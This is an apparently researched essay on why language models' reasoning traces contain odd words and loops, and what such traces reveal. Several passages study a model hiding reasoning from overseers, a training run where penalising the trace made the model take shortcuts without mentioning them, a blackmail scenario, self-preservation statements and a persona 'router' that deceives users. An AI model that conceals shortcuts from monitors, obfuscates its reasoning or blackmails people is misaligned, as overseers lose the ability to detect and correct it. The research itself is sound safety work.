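nostalgebraist went further and asked o3 to think about a string of eight such words until it had worked them out. o3 tried counting letters, looking for anagrams and shifting the alphabet. In the middle of this it fell into a loop and wrote the same 14-word phrase, made of the words it was studying, 14 times over. It then wrote "(lol)" and went back to the puzzle without ever connecting the two. Schoen objects that such tests prove little, because a model may treat text in a prompt quite differently from text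 in its own reasoning channel, and could use a word in one while failing to recognise it in the other. That seems fair as far as prompts go. It is harder to apply to nostalgebraist's loop, which happened inside the reasoning.

### Six possible causes

1a3orn sets out six explanations for strange reasoning text, which can operate together, and says what we should see if each is true.

| Cause | How the odd text arises | What it predicts |
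|---|---|---|
| New, better language | The new usage helps the model solve problems | Word frequencies follow the same law as in human languages; removing the words does a lot of damage |
| Spandrels | The words accompanied success and training reinforced them | Removing them does little or no damage |
| Context refresh | Filler pushes stale ideas further back, so the model can start afresh | The words come in large chunks; removing them does some damage; models with tools need them less |
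| Deliberate obfuscation | The model hides its thinking from people | More odd words where people are likely to be checking; fewer in models trained only on mathematics |
| Natural drift | Nothing holds the language in place | Penalising odd language costs no performance |
| Conflicting shards | Two learned habits fire at once and interfere | More odd text on unusual questions; no large increase over training |

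The law in the first row is the Zipf-Mandelbrot law. If we rank a language's words from most to least common, the frequency of the word at rank r is close to

f(r) = C / (r + q)^s

where C, q and s are constants for that language. 1a3orn expects any code that carries thought to follow it. Spandrels and filler have no need to.

Deliberate obfuscation is the explanation with the least support. If o3 used "marinade" to hide things from its overseers, the word should be more common on alignment puzzles than on dull science questions, but it is slightly less common. A model could in principle use odd words everywhere so that they revealed nothing, but 1a3orn thinks that would take remarkable discipline. Training also seems unlikely to teach a model to hide its reasoning unless the laboratory penalized the content of that reasoning.

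The context refresh explanation has one vivid example. In a test of deliberate underperformance, o3 repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and then "Let's step back", and then reasoned quite clearly. But the prediction about tools looks doubtful. METR's tests of GPT-5 included programming work, and the traces still contained "illusions" and "overshadow". The gibberish from Meta's model was also worst in long software tasks where the model could run commands.

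1a3orn thinks natural drift is at best part of the explanation, because R1's language reward reduced performance somewhat. But that reward measured language mixing, so the result is weak evidence about English words whose meanings have shifted. Conflicting habits can't fully explain "watchers" and "scoreboard", which became steadily more common through a long stretch of training. They might better explain the loops, because the loops multiplied when OpenAI trained o3 on something new.

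A new language and a spandrel differ mainly in what happens when someone deletes the words, which the next section covers. A word may also change category. 1a3orn imagines one that begins as an accident, survives because it happens to get the model out of a rut, and eventually gains a real use.

### Is drift the default?

The people who have read most of these traces disagree about what reinforcement learning does to them when nobody interferes. Schoen thinks that if the reward depends only on results, the meanings of words will drift unless the laboratory does something to the trace to stop it. Schoen doesn't expect an alien language or think loops are inevitable, and compares the drift to changes in private notes or the speech of an isolated community, where nothing keeps the language fixed. Schoen also thinks that simple remedies probably exist. But if laboratories use them, a readable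 trace is mostly evidence about the remedy, not about training.

nostalgebraist thinks the outcome is underdetermined. Current training doesn't press hard on the wording either way, so a model's manner depends on messy details of the setup and on the traces it starts from. 1a3orn agrees and puts most weight on the traces a model sees in mid-training. Both regard o3 as a product of a flawed process. If o3's condition were the default, nostalgebraist would expect some other company to have reached it with a simple recipe and no great concern for readability.

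nostalgebraist's sharpest complaint is about method. If an unreadable model counts as evidence of drift, and a readable one only shows that its makers must have intervened, then no model could ever count against Schoen's view. Schoen makes a similar complaint in return: anyone can blame an unreadable model on a faulty setup after the fact, but that approach would never have predicted the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex.

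How each laboratory treated its traces therefore matters a great deal. More is known now than in October 2025, when a reader of 1a3orn's typology wrote that OpenAI claimed not to train against the chain of thought, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI said nothing either way.

| Model | Pressure on the trace |
|---|---|
| R1-Zero | A required format, and otherwise only a reward for correct answers |
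| R1 | Fine-tuning on readable examples, then a reward for keeping to one language |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | A length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language |
| o3 | Fine-tuning on example traces during safety training, after the main reinforcement learning |
| Claude, before the 4.5 models | Reinforcement learning that acted directly on the trace |
| Claude 4.5 and later | No intended reinforcement of the trace, but fine-tuning on traces from earlier Claude models |

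The DeepSeek entries come from the company's own papers, and the o3 entry is Schoen's description. The Claude entries are from nostalgebraist's summary of what Anthropic has said, but nostalgebraist adds that in several recent Claude models, some training episodes accidentally sent the trace to the grader, which had no instructions for handling it.

R1-Zero is the closest thing to an untouched model, and DeepSeek found it hard to read, as Schoen's view predicts. But its best-documented fault was mixing languages, which doesn't give words new meanings. In the paper on illegible traces, R1-Zero also scored only slightly worse than R1, at 4.59 against 4.30, on a scale where higher is less readable. Either DeepSeek's remedies achieved very little, or the scores are unreliable and the paper is poor evidence for drift.

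There is some reason to distrust the R1 part of that experiment. In April 2026 nostalgebraist repeated it through a different hosting company and got much more readable traces and much higher accuracy. The paper's author had earlier answered this kind of objection by saying that the readable results came from hosts that ran compressed versions of R1, and that the other hosts produced garbled text fairly consistently. But the lower accuracy on the hosts that produced garbled text suggests that those companies had set the model up wrongly.

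o3 is the strongest case for drift, and also an awkward one for Schoen. "Watchers", "Redwood" and "Myself" were all in use before safety training, so the main reinforcement learning was enough to shift o3's vocabulary. The notorious loops are a different matter. After more of the early traces became public, Schoen reported that strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer in them than in the finished o3, and concluded that safety training had caused the increase. That training taught o3 to imitate example traces, and Schoen was surprised that it left the reasoning less readable. nostalgebraist took the point up at once. If a deliberate intervention on the trace can make it worse, we can't assume that Claude's readable traces owe their quality to one. Schoen answers that imitating examples and rewarding pleasant-looking reasoning are different kinds of pressure with different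 effects. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it on o3 itself.

Later GPT models share some of o3's words. METR's published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max include "marinade" and "illusions", and GPT-5 also writes a pair of quotation marks with nothing between them where a word should be. 1a3orn thinks these models aren't separate cases of drift, because OpenAI probably trained them on o3's traces or on something descended from them, so counting each model would count the same drift several times. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and nobody outside the company knows why gpt-oss-120b doesn't use the odd vocabulary. The foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex are harder to explain by inheritance, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had so few. nostalgebraist attributes them to a general tendency in OpenAI's models to overlearn verbal reflexes, which also appears outside the reasoning. For example, one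 GPT-5.2 chat model kept announcing that it wanted to say something "gently".

If large-scale reinforcement learning makes traces unreadable unless something directly prevents it, Claude's traces should have become harder to read once Anthropic stopped reinforcing them. nostalgebraist sees no sign that they did, and suggests that fine-tuning on earlier traces protected the newer models. Schoen replies that every Claude model has had substantial training on its reasoning in some form. Both can be right, since the older models may have had a readable manner because Anthropic reinforced it, and the newer models may have kept that manner because they started with it.

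On this evidence, Schoen is right that rewarding only results doesn't ensure that words keep their ordinary meanings, since some changed in o3's traces. It is much less clear that this usually happens. One family of models shows the effect strongly, but its members are probably not independent of one another. No laboratory has published the experiment that would settle the question, which is to train two copies of a model the same way but put pressure on the trace of only one.

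### Pressure that changes only the words

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the most direct measurement of what pressure on a trace can do, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The measurement comes from a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty meant to stop the model from taking shortcuts also reached its written reasoning, which Dragan and Popa (2026) describe as an accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

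Over the run, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning. The model still took shortcuts, and solution features associated with them became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

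This is a small run, and it concerns a topic more than a style. It still bears on the dispute because pressure removed a whole vocabulary while the behaviour behind it continued. A trace in clean, conventional English may therefore come from a model that reasons that way, or from one that has learned which words to leave out.

Newer models may also have more control over how their reasoning looks. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on CoTControl, a benchmark created after its release that measures how well models control their own chain of thought. Gemini models in general also do better on it than OpenAI's. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can both increase this control. In earlier tests, the open models mostly couldn't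 begin their reasoning with a set sentence when asked. If control keeps improving, a trace's style will depend more on what the model is told or has learned to do, and less on habits it can't control.

The same study finds that models built on a base that predicts ordinary text more accurately can solve more without writing any reasoning down, and that some changes of architecture have the same effect. Traces can also become clipped, then, because a model that needs fewer written steps can leave them out, with or without a penalty. This may partly explain GPT-6 Astra's compressed algebra, which weaker models sometimes failed to follow. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers were saying in September 2026 that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. The year before, OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a paper that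 asked developers to disclose this sort of change.

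## Do the habitual phrases do any reasoning work?

Two models that both write "wait" may share a way of thinking or only a verbal habit. If writing the word leads a model to check its work, then its frequent use tells us something about how the model solves problems. If the word has no effect on the reasoning, two models could sound the same and reason quite differently.

A habitual phrase could be related to the reasoning in three ways. It may cause a check, so that the model re-examines a step because it has just written "wait". It may signal a check that the model was going to make anyway. Or it may do nothing, which would make it a spandrel, or what Kou and colleagues call a ritual. If a word causes checks, adding it should produce more of them and removing it should reduce accuracy. If it only signals them, removing it should have little effect on accuracy, though readers would lose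 a useful sign of trouble. If it does nothing, removing it should only shorten the trace.

### Blocking the words

Researchers can ban a word by forcing its logit, the score behind its probability, very low. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) banned 17 words this way, taken from those QwQ-32B used most on contest problems. The list includes "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", but also "but", "however", "check", "again" and "maybe". The table shows accuracy on three mathematics contests before and after the ban, along with the change in length.

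| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5%, 30% shorter | 73.3% → 71.3%, 16% shorter | 66.7% → 68.0%, 31% shorter |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0%, 28% shorter | 70.0% → 69.3%, 26% shorter | 59.3% → 62.7%, 23% shorter |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7%, 13% shorter | 81.3% → 83.3%, 16% shorter | 66.7% → 64.4%, 14% shorter |

Most of the changes in accuracy are too small to mean much. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so five runs make 150 attempts, and QwQ's two-point loss there amounts to three attempts. Some of the gains may come from the length limit, because a trace that reached 32,768 tokens without finishing counted as wrong. The models clearly kept most of their ability without these words, but they did need the reasoning. When Wang and colleagues prompted QwQ to skip its reasoning, with a limit of 10,000 tokens, its score on AIME 2025 fell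 from 66.7% to 40.0%.

The ban did more harm elsewhere. Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about images, wrote 60% less on one set of visual problems, and its accuracy there dropped from 34.8% to 27.5%. Three smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues say these three were distilled, meaning they learned by imitating a stronger model's traces, and conclude that distilled models depend on the words more than models trained by reinforcement learning do. That may be right, but size could also explain the difference, since the three are smaller than the 32-billion-parameter model they are compared with.

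Another experiment on distilled models had different results. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) banned a longer list of words, that also included "I", "okay", "let" and "perhaps", in two small models trained on R1's traces. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on three of four benchmarks, including a rise from 38.7% to 41.5% on a broad set of academic questions, but lost 1.7 points on grade-school word problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 3 points on the word problems and 5 on AIME. Both models had only 4,096 tokens per response, which is very little for a contest problem, so a ban that shortens traces had more chance to help than in the other study.

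*Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) found that banning certain words lowered accuracy even in larger models. The study identified words that were more likely to open a paragraph in wrong solutions than in right ones, then banned them. Average accuracy over three benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 77.3% in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces and from 74.7% to 70.1% in QwQ. The QwQ result differs from the one in the table above, but the two studies banned different words. The *Oops, Wait* list for QwQ includes "alternatively", but also "the", "in", "if" and "this", and preventing a model from starting paragraphs with such common words can cause problems unrelated to second thoughts.

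### What a ban does to the model

Models can still check their work when words like "wait" are banned. Yu and colleagues had a language model sort responses by whether they contained any verification or reconsideration. On the word problems, almost all of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses that had contained some still did when the words were banned. In one response, the model writes "There must be a mistake in my understanding", then rereads the question and changes its answer. Wang and colleagues show something similar in Qwen3-32B. On one problem, it derived essentially the same algebra five times when the words were available, but without them it rejected a false root, checked its solution in both equations and stopped.

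So another phrase can replace a banned one, and if a ban doesn't lower accuracy, that shows only that the model didn't need that particular word. Asking models to avoid phrases works even less well than banning them. When Yu and colleagues asked the models to avoid a list of informal expressions, "wait" became more frequent on some questions, perhaps because the instruction contained the word.

If a model is already heading for a check before it writes the opening phrase, it makes sense that the check would survive without that phrase. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) examines activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads and writes, just before "wait" appears. It identifies a small set of patterns in them that raise or lower the probability of the word. Changing these patterns also changed what the model did next, such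 as whether it started again from the beginning, recalled a fact or double-checked. Banning the word leaves the patterns in place. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) similarly finds that the internal signal for a reasoning operation builds up over a passage, and that it can be strong at one occurrence of a token, even a comma, and weak at another.

Banning a word can also do damage unrelated to the word's function, because it pushes the model into text it would not normally write, known as off-policy text. Yu and colleagues tried to allow for this by also banning random words and words as frequent as the markers. Both controls gave lower accuracy than banning the markers, which suggests the markers are a special case. But the random list included "first", "total", "value" and "result", which are useful words in a mathematics problem, so it is a rather harsh control.

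In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt, a pause or an ethical worry into a model's reasoning in a scenario where it could decide to blackmail someone. Sentences written by hand, or copied from another model or another trace, had almost no effect on how often the model chose blackmail. The effects were much larger when the researchers sampled the model repeatedly at the same point until it produced a sentence with the same meaning by itself. Of the handwritten sentences, 24.5% changed nothing in the text that followed, compared with 11.4% of the model's own. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) analysed activations and found that models represented their own reasoning differently from the same reasoning in another style, which may explain part of this gap.

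Macar and colleagues also address the problem of substitutes by resampling a sentence until its content stays out of the whole trace, then measuring the effect on the outcome. Plans were hard to remove and mattered to the outcome. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them made little difference. The equivalent test of "wait" would resample until a trace contained no check in any wording. It would measure the effect of checking, which is probably more interesting than the effect of the word.

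### Adding the words

Adding a word is also off-policy, but it can have large effects. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests whether a model corrects an error or builds on it. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't normally reason at length, scored 57%, but 90% when the researchers appended "Wait". Its reasoning counterpart, a later version of R1, scored 91%. Qwen3-14B went from 12% to 87%, slightly above the 84% it reached in its reasoning mode. These models evidently could correct errors but needed a prompt to do so. However, the test supplies an error, and most sentences in an ordinary trace don't contain one.

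d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tried a longer cue on problems without planted errors. They asked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve each problem, then asked again with "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Of 320,000 pairs of attempts, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The cue did almost nothing for cryptic crosswords (9.7% to 10.2%) or for sliding-block puzzles, which the model could hardly ever solve. The comparison can't separate "wait" from the instruction to think step by step, which is known to help by itself.

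The same study found that unprompted changes of approach are associated with worse results. In mathematics, 14.4% of traces with such a change were correct, compared with 32.7% of traces without one. Part of the gap arises because harder problems lead to more of these changes, but about 8 points remained when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) likewise found fewer reflection words in correct answers than in wrong ones, in two small models trained on R1's traces. These findings don't show that hesitation causes mistakes, because a model has more reason to hesitate when an attempt is going badly.

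Hwang and colleagues found that what follows a "wait" depends on how the model learned the word. They cut traces off at many points, asked for an answer each time, and tracked the probability of the correct one, which tended to jump suddenly. They then compared two models built on the same Qwen base and trained on R1's traces, one with about 800,000 examples and the other, s1.1-32B, with about 1,000. Before the jump, s1.1-32B wrote about one and a half times as many "waits" as the other model. But the other model's "waits" before the jump were about four times as likely to come shortly before a large rise in the probability of the correct answer.

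The two models have nearly the same voice, but the word seems to accompany progress much more reliably in one than in the other. Hwang and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, and the heavily trained model may simply be better at mathematics. Even so, the difference is a good reason not to assume that models with similar wording think alike.

### Whether second thoughts change the answer

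Researchers can also study what the checks achieve without altering the trace. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked each place where a trace reached a candidate answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 marks they checked. The researchers counted everything between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection, whatever its wording.

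More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what a careful person would do.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because most reflections have nothing to correct. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, gets 70 right at first, and reflects four times on every problem. If it fixes three of the 30 wrong answers and spoils none of the right ones, only 3 of its 400 reflections, or 0.75%, are corrections, but they fix a tenth of its mistakes. For someone who needs the right answer, that might be worth the extra tokens.

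The definition also leaves out every check made before the first candidate answer. If a model writes "wait" during its first derivation and catches a dropped minus sign, that counts as part of the first try. So Kang and colleagues show that rechecking a finished answer seldom changes it, but not that earlier checks are useless. On hard problems the first answer came later in the trace, which leaves more room for such checks.

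A second experiment by Kang and colleagues helps explain why reflective text spreads between models even so. They cut traces off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then fine-tuned two ordinary chat models on each version, keeping the total number of tokens the same. With traces from Qwen3-8B, models trained on six-answer traces scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on one-answer traces. Getting the first answer right more often accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suspect that the longer traces help because they show several routes to the same result. Developers therefore have a reason to train on text full of second thoughts, and the new model will pick up the wording along with the mathematics.

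### Whether the words match the model's belief

A check that changes nothing could still be sincere if the model was in doubt at the time. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this by training probes for R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The probes are small classifiers that read a model's activations and predict which of four options it will give as its final answer. The researchers ran them at every point in each trace, and also interrupted the models and made them answer at once. A separate language model, reading only the text, judged when the reasoning model had committed to an answer.

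On MMLU, general-knowledge and academic questions that mostly need recall, the probes usually predicted the final answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. One question asked what people meant by "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability of over 90% from the first step, but R1 wrote that it needed to "recall" the term and then went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, predictions from the probe and from the text improved at about the same pace, as we would expect if the model were working out the answer as it wrote.

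The turning points are more informative than the text as a whole. Boppana and colleagues counted reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking in R1's traces on the easier questions. They found 20 per 1,000 steps in traces where the probe stayed above 90% throughout, and 45 in the rest. They say turning points appear "almost exclusively" where the model's belief shifts a lot, but these counts support the weaker claim that turning points are about half as common when R1 is sure, and that some of them don't reflect real uncertainty.

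The timing of reconsiderations relative to shifts in the probe was also inconsistent. On the easier questions, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift as at other times, which would fit a change that began before the model wrote about it. This pattern did not hold on the harder questions. In gpt-oss, reconsiderations tended to come before the shift, which would fit the writing causing it. Changing the length of the window or the size of the shift altered the results substantially, so the evidence for either order is weak.

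A small result from Macar and colleagues supports a link between "wait" and doubt. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and studied traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. The unmentioned hint had made the model less inclined to stop and reconsider.

### Openers, filler and odd words

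In their inconclusive experiment, Kou and colleagues inserted other words besides "Wait," after a correct step, which allows a rough comparison of openers with filler. Olmo 3's final zero-RL model revised 21.3% of the time after "Hold on,", about as often as after "Wait,". It revised 13.2% of the time after "Hmm," and 5.4% after "Okay,", which was about the same as after "Next," and slightly below the 6.7% with nothing inserted. These percentages are unreliable because they come from a language model's labels, which agreed only weakly with people's. The ranking is at least plausible, and the base model produced much the same one.

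Phrases that open a check, then, seem to help start it, but no single word seems essential. "Hold on" does as well as "wait", and a model that can't write either usually finds another way to begin. Small models on hard problems are the most likely exception. The words also carry some information about doubt, as the planted-mistake test showed for Olmo 3. When two models both write "wait", the similarity is therefore at least partly a shared habit of checking, although one model's checks may be much better. Kou and colleagues tried blocking the word in four models only after steps where the model was already confident, and the results did not meet the criteria they had set in advance. Useless checks seem hard to identify from the outside.

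Filler such as "okay" and "alright" seems to do little at the point where it appears, though the evidence is thin because the studies that banned it also banned the openers. "Hmm" falls somewhere in between. Filler at the start of a trace may be different. Four opening words from Opus 4.8 made GLM-5.2's traces less than half as long, so even a phrase that looks empty can affect how the model writes the rest of the trace.

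There is very little evidence on whether repeated odd words, such as o3's "marinade" and "disclaim", help the model reason. The obvious test is to block them, but outsiders can't do this with o3 because OpenAI doesn't let them control how it picks its tokens, and OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, doesn't use these words. *State over Tokens* (2025) gives a reason not to dismiss the words as noise. A model produces each token in a separate round of computation, and the text carries its progress from one round to the next, so a token could store something useful that is unrelated to its English meaning. But this argument is about reasoning tokens in general and doesn't show that "marinade" stores anything. The word's frequency doesn't show it either, since "wait" is also very frequent and large models can mostly do without it.

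## What do the three explanations of a uniform voice predict?

Phrases such as "wait" partly reflect a real habit of checking, so a uniform voice could reflect more than wording. Training could have turned the model into one agent that pursues its goals in the same way whatever character it plays. The voice could also be a working habit that reveals little about character, like the terse notes most doctors write. Or models could sound alike because they learned from the same text.

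### Three explanations

According to the one-policy explanation, heavy reinforcement learning has merged the model's dispositions, and the uniform voice is a sign of this. Training adjusts a single network and strengthens whatever earns reward. It would therefore replace both a cautious character's habit of asking and a reckless one's habit of guessing with the approach that scores best, and the wording would become more uniform too.

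Every model has one policy in the formal sense, so this explanation can be tested only if "one policy" means something stricter. It could mean that the model's choices depend very little on which character it is playing. Suppose a programming task offers a shortcut that the automatic tests would miss, and we ask the model to do the task as a scrupulous engineer and then as a lazy one. If it takes the shortcut in 30% of attempts either way, the characters differ only in style, as this explanation predicts. Rates of 5% and 60% would show that the character also affects what the model does.

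According to the register explanation, the voice is a style that the model has learned for working through problems and that any of its characters can use. Both engineers might write "Wait, the tests never try a negative number", but only the scrupulous one would then fix the code.

If shared training data explains the uniform voice, the voice only shows what the model has read. Kou and colleagues found that models mostly pick up "wait" from reasoning traces in their training text, which could happen whether or not a model's characters had merged. The voice would then be poor evidence of the model's character, just as an accent is poor evidence of whether someone is honest.

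The last two explanations are compatible, since one concerns how the model uses the voice and the other where the voice came from. But they differ on how closely the voice should follow what the model is doing. If the voice is a register suited to a kind of work, it should fade when there is nothing to work out. If it is left over from training text, it could appear wherever the prompt resembles that text, as when R1 used mathematical reasoning to draw pictures out of text characters.

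### What linguists mean by register

The linguist T. B. W. Reid first used the term "register" in 1956, and in the 1960s other linguists adopted it to separate how language varies with its use from how it varies with its user. For example, two chemists may both write "Added 5 ml acid. Cloudy. Filtered, 0.42 g." in their laboratory notes, but that line doesn't show which of them would repeat a disappointing measurement and which would quietly drop it. Zwicky and Zwicky (1981), in *Telegraphic registers in written English*, studied registers like this, in which economy matters most, and related their forms to the settings where people use them. The clipped traces that models write under a length penalty look like another case.

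People change their language a good deal from one situation to another. *The role of situation in individual style* (2023) compares the memoirs, official letters and speeches of four American presidents, and finds that even those with a well-defined style consistently adjusted it to the situation. Gracheva (2023) studied social groups across many registers and found that register predicted how people wrote. Within a register, age and gender did not predict differences, although the members of each group still varied widely.

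Individuals still differ when they write in the same register. *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis* (Grieve, 2023) compares 130 newspaper columns by William Hague with 130 by Charles Moore, two conservative Englishmen of similar background who both wrote for the *Daily Telegraph*. The frequencies of common words clearly separated the two. An analysis that linguists use to compare registers found nearly the same pattern, and Grieve concludes that people have recognisable styles because each person writes in a slightly different register in the same situation.

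If that also holds for a model's characters, the scrupulous engineer and the lazy one should write traces that are broadly similar in style but differ in small, consistent ways. A statistical classifier might detect these differences even if a reader doesn't notice them.

The opposite mistake is to treat a shared phrase as a personal one. *Authorship identification under domain shift*, a survey of methods for working out who wrote a text, describes how the linguist Mollin searched three million words for expressions peculiar to Tony Blair. Most of the candidates turned out to belong to the register. The survey suggests comparing different writers within one register and the same writers across several. For a model, that means giving two characters the same problem, and then having one character solve a problem, write a letter and write a story.

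The comparison with laboratory notes is weak because a chemist does most of the thinking away from the notebook, while a model does some of its thinking in the trace. A style that prompts a recheck after every step could therefore lead models with quite different characters to the same decision, even though their aims still differed.

### The persona selection model

Anthropic's persona selection model, published in February 2026, is the fullest account of those characters. Its central idea is that later training selects and refines the Assistant from the many characters learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues predict the effect of any training example by asking what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. They expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

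The rule accounts for some odd results. Models trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people. When the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code did not make the model broadly malicious, because someone who writes it on request need not be malicious. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century, saying that the United States had 38 states.

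On a strong version of this idea, training works like updating on evidence. In an invented example, the model starts with an 88% chance that the Assistant is a careful engineer, 10% that it is a careless one and 2% that it is malicious. These three would write a certain piece of insecure code 1%, 30% and 50% of the time. To update on that code, we multiply each chance by its rate and rescale, which gives 18%, 61% and 20%. Carelessness is now the most likely explanation, but malice is about ten times as likely as before.

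One objection to persona selection is that it is too easy to apply after the fact. Most insecure code comes from careless people, so if the models had stayed harmless, a supporter could have said the theory predicted that. The calculation partly answers this, because malice becomes more likely even when carelessness explains the code better. But the size of that increase depends on rates nobody has measured. The objection applies less to the bird names, because the people who used them mostly lived in the nineteenth century.

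The same arithmetic applies to the voice. If the scrupulous engineer and the lazy one are equally likely to write "wait", training a model on the word doesn't make either character more likely. A way of writing can change a model's character only if it is evidence about the writer. GPT-6 Astra's "so sum3" fits an impatient expert better than a patient teacher, so training a model hard on such notes might make it somewhat impatient as well as brief.

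The more recent *Story Imprinting* (2026) supports the general idea. Researchers trained models on stories about pairs of characters who behaved in opposite ways, and the Assistant took on the behaviour of whichever character was more like an assistant. It did so even when the cue for the behaviour came in the first message, though less often than in longer conversations.

### How much agency lies outside the persona

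Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their model is. They consider a range of possibilities, from a masked shoggoth with alien aims of its own to an operating system with no aims of its own, with others in between.

The router is between those ends. It is a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks. Their example has two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system deceives its users even though neither character lies.

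Agency could also come from another character playing the Assistant, as an actor plays Hamlet. A faithful actor would not change how the Assistant behaves, but an unfaithful one might use the role to serve its own goals. Or the model may be writing a story in which the Assistant appears, and the plot may require a helpful assistant to behave badly even though the Assistant has no plan to.

Some evidence counts against both a strong shoggoth and a single policy. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, the model didn't write a poem. It continued the line as if the text came from a data file, much as a base model would. A model with one settled way of acting should act the same way without the formatting.

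Another experiment points the other way. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers two tasks, one harmless and one about poisoning a city's water supply, and flips a coin to choose between them. Asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads", which led to the harmless task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas the base model usually gave the two nearly equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had evidently affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. That could mean that the whole network now has those preferences, as the one-policy explanation suggests, or that one character's traits have spread to the others. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle much either way.

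If a model treats its reasoning trace as the Assistant's thinking, persona selection predicts that the trace will stay legible, because the Assistant is a human-like character. In that case, o3's odd vocabulary would be evidence against the theory. If the model treats the trace as just scratch work, persona selection makes no prediction about it. A model's trace and answer can also contradict each other. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its trace that this was correct, but began its answer by saying that it was not. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model was trying to combine contradictory ideas of what the Assistant would say.

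### What more reinforcement learning might do

Their larger doubt is about the future. They expect most agency to remain with personas, for two reasons. The first is that post-training mainly draws out abilities the base model already has, though they think more training could weaken this reason. The evidence for it is mixed. Models struggle to learn ciphers that were rare in their pretraining data, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to gain new abilities. The second reason is that reusing a character is the easiest way to satisfy training that consists of helpful conversation, much as evolution turned one set of forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. It is less clear how that would change, unless developers begin to train models on work no human character would do, such as running hundreds of factories directly.

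Reinforcement learning can create agents that aren't characters. For example, networks that started from random numbers and saw no human games learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. Language models can already play many characters before reinforcement learning begins, so the open question is how far it moves them away from those characters. Post-training grew a lot during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not notice their account of models as characters becoming less useful, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

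*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (Bostock, 2026) is more pessimistic about personas, but it gives one of the clearest arguments for treating them as separate from the voice. In Bostock's account, the simplest form of reasoning is one where the model proposes an answer, writes "wait…", proposes another from scratch, and picks the best after a few rounds. This procedure doesn't need a character, but character affects which answers the model proposes and which it picks. If a baby is sitting between a robot and the coffee machine, a friendly persona would not propose kicking the baby aside, and would reject the plan if it came up.

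That is close to the register explanation, but Bostock doesn't expect the friendly persona to last. Pretraining data contain no superintelligent characters, so a model trained far beyond human ability would have to extrapolate what its persona wants. Reinforcement learning would add its own biases, and Bostock sees no reason for the result to match what people would value after similar growth. One reply in the discussion is that motives strengthened throughout training should mostly persist, because nothing special happens to a model when it becomes superintelligent.

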